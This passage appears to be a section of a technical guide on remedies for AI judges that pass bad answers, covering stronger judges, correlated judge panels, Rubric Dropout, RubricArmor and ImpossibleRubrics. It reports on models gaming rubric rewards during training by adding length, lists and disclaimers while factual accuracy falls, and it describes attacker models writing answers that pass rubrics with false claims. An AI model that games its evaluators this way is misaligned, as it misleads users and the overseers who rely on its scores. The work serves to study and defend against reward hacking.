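A team that finds that its judge is passing bad answers can switch to a more capable judge, require several judges to agree, or rewrite the rubric. These remedies reduce different errors, so the team needs some idea of why score and quality diverged before choosing one.

### A stronger judge

A stronger judge applies the rubric more accurately, which kept the share of wrong new credits low and steady in the training runs described earlier. A fairly small model can be a strong judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues screened possible judges, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference panel on 90 to 91% of criteria, nearly as often as GPT-OSS-120B (92%) or GPT-5 (93%). Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 62 to 68% and wrongly passed about a third of all criteria. Size is a poor guide to a judge's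 accuracy, so a team has to test each one.

However, a rubric can favour worse answers even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model they had trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. The three frontier models on the reference panel judged every pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

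The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for the rubric-free judges probably strengthened their preference for the untrained model. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, and training had nearly tripled the length of the answers. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so it is unclear which set they would have chosen.

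The make-up of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

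These rubrics had about 26 criteria each. If the criteria had equal weight, a new paragraph that met two more of them but made a false claim would gain two points and typically lose at most one, or none if no criterion covered the claim.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that satisfied more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the number of inclusion criteria satisfied was almost uncorrelated with the proportion of claims that were incorrect (−0.01), so the answers may have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest training models on rubrics with different weights, which would test the explanation directly.

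In the same comparison on HealthBench, the overall rating fell less, by 0.24 points. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things a response should avoid, which could help explain why judges with and without the rubric agreed more often there (58.5% of the time, against 27.8%). That weighting can't explain why the rating fell less, because the training never used HealthBench's rubrics.

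Training with a stronger judge still did less damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A stronger judge would probably help a promotion gate too, but even a judge that never misapplies the rubric can have a high false-pass rate measured against true quality.

A stronger judge may not exist when the model being tested is already one of the best. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

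### A panel of judges

Suppose two judges each pass 20% of bad answers, and the gate accepts an answer only if both pass it. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of bad answers get through (0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same errors, the second judge adds nothing and 20% get through. In general, if f is each judge's false-pass rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors on bad answers,

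chance that both pass a bad answer = f² + ρ × f × (1 − f).

Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, adding a second judge cuts false passes from 20% to 10%.

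For larger panels, the result also depends on how the judges' errors overlap. The next table shows the results if all the judges share one verdict on 39% of answers and decide independently on the rest. Each judge alone passes 90% of good answers.

| Judges who must all pass the answer | Bad answers passed, independent errors | Bad answers passed, correlation 0.39 | Good answers passed, correlation 0.39 |
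|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 8% | 59% |

Adding judges beyond the third hardly reduces false passes but causes more good answers to be rejected. A majority vote of three judges would pass 14% of bad answers and 94% of good ones. These numbers depend on how the judges' errors overlap. If answers varied smoothly in how misleading they were, a unanimous vote of nine judges would pass about 2% of bad answers, still tens of thousands of times the rate for independent errors.

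Kohli's panel shows the same problem in real verdicts. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli also calculates how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of k correlated ones:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

A panel of nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

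Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each company was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best one. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A panel therefore helps a team that doesn't know which judge is best, but a team with enough human labels to identify the best judge may do as well with that judge alone.

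Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings, because people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were equivalent to 2.0. Kohli didn't test models that grade long answers against detailed rubrics, and their errors might overlap to a greater or lesser degree.

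Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such similarity makes AI models less effective at supervising one another. A judge may also favour answers from its own model family (self-preference), and adding more judges from that family won't correct this.

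### Panels under optimisation

Those correlations were measured on answers that nobody had tuned to raise the judges' scores. Research on reward models has studied training against a whole panel, called an ensemble there. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking, based on experiments with synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

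In one experiment, researchers trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one learned from. They then trained each on the same preference data with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But reward models built from different language models picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, so similar accuracy on a fixed sample hid large differences in what each model would reward.

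Averaging five reward models cancelled some of these individual errors. On a summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues picked the best of several summaries and used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary summary. The larger model rated the winner higher 85.3% of the time when one reward model chose it, 87.3% with five that shared a starting model, and 90% with five that had different starting models. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest of the five, generally worked no better than the average.

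Ensembles of reward models did not prevent errors that every member shared. Reinforcement learning against an ensemble that scored helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. The members agreed in each case, so their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

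*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble grows, training against it converges on the model with the highest average reward across its members. If the members' errors average out to zero, that model also has the highest true reward. If the members share a bias, adding more of them only makes training converge on the model with the highest biased average.

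If three judges must agree before a model version is promoted, the search for versions that pass will tend to find answers that mislead all three. The judges' errors can therefore be more correlated on later candidates' answers than they were on the incumbent's.

### Varying the criteria during training

The rubric gives a model a fixed target. Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, which changes that target at every training step. The judge still grades every criterion, but the reward leaves out a random 30% or 50% of them and always keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a question get their rewards from the same subset, so they remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

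Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose two answers each score four points above their group's average, one through a single four-point criterion and the other through four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of two, while the second's has a standard deviation of one. The noisier signal should make a model slower to learn tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

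The table shows the reference judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject | Model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
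| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain disappeared when Yang and colleagues ran that setting (4 billion parameters, 50% dropout) a second time. The score was 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The science results are more convincing because all six comparisons favoured dropout, though each comes from a single run.

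Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so a team would gain more by stopping training at the peak. The largest science model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, about ten points above its average late in training with dropout. To find that peak, the team needs a reference judge or another independent signal, which dropout does not require.

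Some rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the model usually still earns credit for the behaviour. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together. In the paper's main comparison, it added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again depends on the choice of runs, because in the earlier pair at that setting, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

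A team that only optimises prompts could apply this idea by giving the optimiser feedback on a different subset of criteria each round and reserving the full rubric for the gate. None of these studies tested this. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Attacking the rubric before using it

To find missing criteria, a team can try to write bad answers that pass. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a separate study from the one on dropout, automated this with a method called RubricArmor:

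1. A language model writes a rubric for a task.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes the failure.
3. A judge checks that the answer really gets full marks. A second judge, which can't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.
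5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

In one of the paper's examples, the first rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. At the support desk, an attacker might write a polite reply that meets every criterion but confirms a refund that doesn't exist. A repaired rubric could require evidence of the refund, but the judge would then need access to the payment record.

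The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers. On one group of tests, the repairs lengthened the rubrics only slightly, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

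Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with the rubrics as rewards. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. This is only indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking, because the study did not track a training judge and a reference judge over time as the earlier studies did. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the final models, so the two graders may also share preferences. RubricArmor uses one language model as the attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer, and that model could miss the same fault in all four roles.

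*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often newly written rubrics fail under attack. Its benchmark has 169 tasks that press for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One task demands an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved there was no effect. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining the lack of evidence scored 36.

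Each task comes with a certificate, a hidden statement of what the documents do and don't support. An attacker tries to write a high-scoring answer, and a checking model compares it with the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics from 11 models were exploited on 8 to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main test. They were exploited on 36 to 98% of another set of 45 tasks, which Qin and colleagues had selected because earlier rubrics failed on them. Rubrics that followed the certificates failed on none of the 45, so a good rubric was possible for these tasks.

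Better instructions helped somewhat. When Qin and colleagues told three of the models to reward faithful use of evidence, the rates on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%. Drafts from the same model also varied. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45, some were exploitable and others weren't. A team could therefore write several drafts, attack each one and keep the most resistant.

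The rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the checking model. For one set of rubrics and attacks, the exploitation rate was 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 checked the answers, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 wrote those rubrics, so it may have overlooked faults that it had also built into them, but the other two models may have been too strict. The tasks are also unusual because the honest response to each is that the evidence is insufficient. A support desk would face a similar case if a customer demanded an exact date for a refund whose timing depends on the customer's bank.

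### What the remedies cost and which errors they reduce

The reference judge in the dropout study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, cost $0.15 and $0.60, so the reference judge was 20 times as expensive for input and 25 times for output. If grading one answer takes 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, grading a suite of 200 answers costs $0.18 with GPT-4o-mini and $4.20 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grading the answers from a training run like the medical ones by Mahmoud and colleagues, about a million in all, would cost $900 with GPT-4o-mini and $21,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

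The stronger judge is cheap enough to use as a gate. But once it decides promotions, the search will start to favor versions that pass because of the judge's errors, and the team will need a person or another system to check it.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Wrong passes on criteria in the rubric | Missing criteria, and errors the stronger judge also makes | 20 to 25 times the price per token in the example above |
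| Panel | Errors specific to one judge | Errors that the judges share | The price of each extra judge, on every answer |
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on a few easy criteria during training | Missing criteria, and much of the late decline | No extra judge calls |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Faults that its own models don't recognise | Several model calls per round, once for each rubric |
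| Stress test with certificates | Use of rubrics that reward unsupported claims | Faults that the certificates don't cover | Expert work to establish what the evidence supports |

A stronger judge, a panel and a better rubric all address a higher false-pass rate caused by the judge or the rubric. They do little about a candidate that fits the suite's own cases or passes by luck. They also do little about faulty labels like those in Wahi's tax-clause example, which a stronger judge might follow even more strictly.
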